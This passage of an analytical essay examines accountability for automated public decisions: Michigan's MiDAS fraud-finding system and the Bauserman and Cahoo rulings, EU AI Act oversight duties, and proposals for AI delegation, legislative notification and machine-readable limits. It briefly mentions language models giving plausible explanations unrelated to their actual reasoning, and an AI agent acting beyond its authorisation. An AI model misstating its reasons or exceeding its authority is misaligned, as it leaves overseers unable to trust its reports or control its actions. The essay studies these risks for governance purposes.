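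Some people never saw the questions. Teddy Broe no longer received benefits, so he had stopped checking the online account where the agency sent its messages. The agency charged him more than $8,000, including interest and penalties, and took his tax refunds. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the program's conclusions. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

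Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%. In the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeal, that figure comes from the state's Auditor General, who had reviewed 22,000 fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) instead attributes the figure to an initial state review of more than 50,000 flagged cases. If 93% of 22,000 findings were wrong, about 20,500 were false. The commonly cited total of about 40,000 people falsely accused would be closer to 80% of 50,000 cases, though one person could have several cases. These rates apply to the fraud accusations, not to all the claims MiDAS processed.

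### The state's liability in *Bauserman*

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. It returned his money, so the lawsuit was about whether he could also recover damages for the violation of his rights.

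Michigan's constitution forbids the state to take property without due process of law, which generally means fair notice and a chance to be heard. It does not expressly provide for damages, but in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided in July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can still claim them from the state. They cannot do so if the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied to the MiDAS claims.

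Governmental immunity was no defence, as a majority of the same court had already agreed in 1987. The state was also liable for its agents' actions whether or not they had followed an official policy. This is vicarious liability applied to constitutional rights, and claimants do not have to identify the official at fault.

Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes let courts award damages, but would have refused them here. The first objection has some merit, because judges do not have to balance a state's budget. But a legislature that failed to supervise its agency may be slow to compensate the victims. Federal courts have moved the other way. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts *Bauserman* with a US Supreme Court ruling from the same year that almost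 ended claims for damages based directly on the federal constitution.

The court assumed in its ruling that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the parties settled before a trial could test them. Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. CBS News' *Judge OKs $20M deal in mess over jobless aid determinations* notes that refunds had already gone out.

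Most of the roughly 40,000 people received nothing from the settlement. According to Dwyer (2022), only those whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 qualified. Bauserman sued exactly six months after that date, and state law gave claimants six months from the first seizure to act. People whose money the state first took before 9 March were too late, though the program had treated them the same way.

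### The officials and vendors in *Cahoo*

Other claimants sued in federal court under section 1983, a statute that lets people claim damages from a person who violates their federal rights while exercising state power. Because the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that a state is not a "person" under the statute, the claimants sued 19 agency staff and three contractors.

Officials facing such claims can plead qualified immunity. To overcome it, a claimant has to show that the official violated a right that existing law clearly established at the time. This requirement is meant to give officials fair warning of what is unlawful. In 2019 the appeals court let the main claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had ended people's benefits without notice or a hearing. Courts had forbidden that for decades, and the agency's use of a computer to do it made no difference.

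The result changed once the court had evidence. The trial judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action and dismissed the claims against most of the staff. Four plaintiffs remained when the Sixth Circuit ruled again in June 2023, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). None had lost ongoing payments. The agency had sent each of them notices allowing 30 days to protest, and had taken money or refused new benefits only months or years later. The judges found, by two votes to one, that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful, so they granted immunity to the last two officials.

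The majority thought it made no sense to let a computer make findings about a claimant's intent. But it would have decided the case the same way if staff had done the work by hand, and wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it". It also declined to decide whether the notices had violated the constitution, so an official who sends similar notices can still argue that no court has clearly forbidden them.

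Responsibility was also divided among several officials. Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director six months after MiDAS started, and Stephen Geskey took over policies and procedures around the time of the launch. Another official had led the project, and a fourth had headed the team that drafted many of the forms. Under section 1983, supervisors are liable only for their own acts. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, called Moffett-Massey and Geskey "masters of the entire MiDAS program" and would have let a jury decide. In her view, the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, before any money changed hands.

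Two of the vendors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, remained defendants at that point. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described both as having played key roles. Private companies cannot count on qualified immunity, which the US Supreme Court denied to a private prison company's guards in 1997. A vendor can still argue that it built what the agency ordered.

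For government AI, *Bauserman* is the better model because the claimant does not have to find the one official who chose a harmful setting, and the state can recover money from a careless vendor under its contract. But a claim against the state does little to deter the individuals responsible, so this model would also need something like the Senior Managers Regime.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

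The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance for uses it classes as "high-risk", including systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also generally keep the system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that would be too short for many benefit disputes.

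Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Regulators can find a breach without proving intent. They can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

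None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses described here, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities with older systems may have longer. The Act as passed in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2030, unless the system's design was significantly changed before then. Under that rule, an agency that introduced a benefits model in November 2027 could have more than two years to comply, but one that introduced it in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

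The Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, because staff trained it on past applications. It might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The Act also exempts military uses. Its duty to give reviewers authority and support improves on a requirement for human approval alone, but courts have yet to decide whether an official with four minutes per file has enough support.

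| Regime | Who answers | What someone must prove | Who holds the evidence | Consequence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Employer | Employee's wrong | Employer | Damages | Constant |
| Failure to prevent | Company | Associate's crime; company proves its precautions | Company | Fine or settlement | Rare |
| Senior Managers Regime | Named manager | Failure to take reasonable steps | Firm | Fine or ban | Rare |
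| Air accident investigation | Nobody is blamed | No fault | Investigators | Safety recommendations | Routine |
| *Bauserman* claim | State | Violation of a constitutional right | Agency | Damages | New in 2022 |
| Section 1983 claim | Official or vendor | Own violation; for officials, of clearly established law | Agency and vendor | Damages | Common, often blocked |
| EU oversight duties | Provider and user | Breach of duty | Provider and user | Orders; fines on public bodies optional | Not yet applicable |

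### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long had to control agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* takes rules from American administrative law and applies them to AI systems that help govern other AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies generally consult the public before making rules. They must also give their true reasons, because courts reject justifications invented afterwards. A judge can check whether these requirements were met without being an expert in the subject.

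One example is a risk threshold at which an AI company would have to evaluate its systems more thoroughly. An AI system could do the research and propose the threshold, and an accountable human might still accept or reject it. A benefits agency could work similarly. Parliament would decide which facts a program may use, the program would propose a rule for which claims to check, and a named official would adopt the rule after public comment.

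However, this approach depends on the stated reasons being the real ones. Michael McDonald claimed that he had decided which humanities grants to cancel, but his email contradicted him. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and there may be no other record that reveals the mismatch. The paper suggests inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning. Those methods would have to become reliable enough for a court to use, and the paper describes its analysis as preliminary.

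### Notifying legislatures within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm who was responsible for the deployment and that someone had assessed its proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the technical reviewers in private, because a false written summary is easier to produce than consistent false answers from several witnesses.

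The paper examines oversight bodies in six countries and concludes that at most one, the United States, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Australia's intelligence committee may not review particular operations. The British committee can consider one only if the prime minister agrees that it is no longer under way, so the head of the government can block scrutiny of it. The paper favors Canada's approach, in which a minister may delay a review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the delay ends when the operation does.

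American law already requires the Pentagon to report sensitive military operations, such as attempts to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours. The Pentagon also briefs congressional committees every quarter on offensive cyber operations. Requiring a notice for each autonomous deployment would therefore extend an existing practice.

The historical evidence for the proposal is weaker. Two of its three case studies concern Russia and China, and the paper acknowledges that China has no comparable committee to notify. Only the third tests what a democratic legislature might have done. It covers Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment attributed to the United States and Israel.

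A government could also avoid the duty by never formally finding that an operation qualified. Malik and colleagues recognise this and would attach the duty to the authorisation itself. But a committee that receives no notice cannot tell whether there was no operation or the government hid one. To find out, it would need an independent inspector with access to the military's systems. The duty also would not apply when an agent did something nobody had authorised, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

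### Machine-readable limits and an accountable officer

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the limits on an AI system's authority into the system. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent register would link each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Lawyers would write the system's limits as ordinary legal clauses paired with rules a computer can apply. Before the system acted, a separate program would allow the act, block it or refer it to a human. An AI agent that created another could pass on no more authority than it had.

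Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. AULA would record that officer's name, the limits of the delegated authority, and every later transfer of responsibility. In a fictional example, a rescue drone loses contact with its base in the mountains. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan and blocks any that violates it, and the drone sends its records to the base once it reconnects.

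This design would have helped in some of the earlier cases. A grants system that accepted cancellations only with the NEH Chair's digital key would have stopped Justin Fox from sending the notices alone, though McDonald might have lent him the key. The design is still unproven. Blycha and colleagues are comparing it with existing controls in computer simulations but have not published quantitative results. They also accept that their claims about preventing failures still need a formal specification, and that an operator with enough motive could run agents outside the framework.

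The more serious difficulty is that AULA can enforce a written rule but cannot verify the facts the rule depends on. A clause permitting attacks only on recorded military sites would have allowed the Minab strike, because the database recorded the school as one. AULA can check where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it, but an unaltered record can still be years out of date. The AULA paper also concedes that the system cannot prevent an officer from approving an act without evaluating it. It would only record the approval under that officer's name. An officer with two minutes per target would then be easier to blame, but no better able to notice signs that a site is a school, such as a football pitch.
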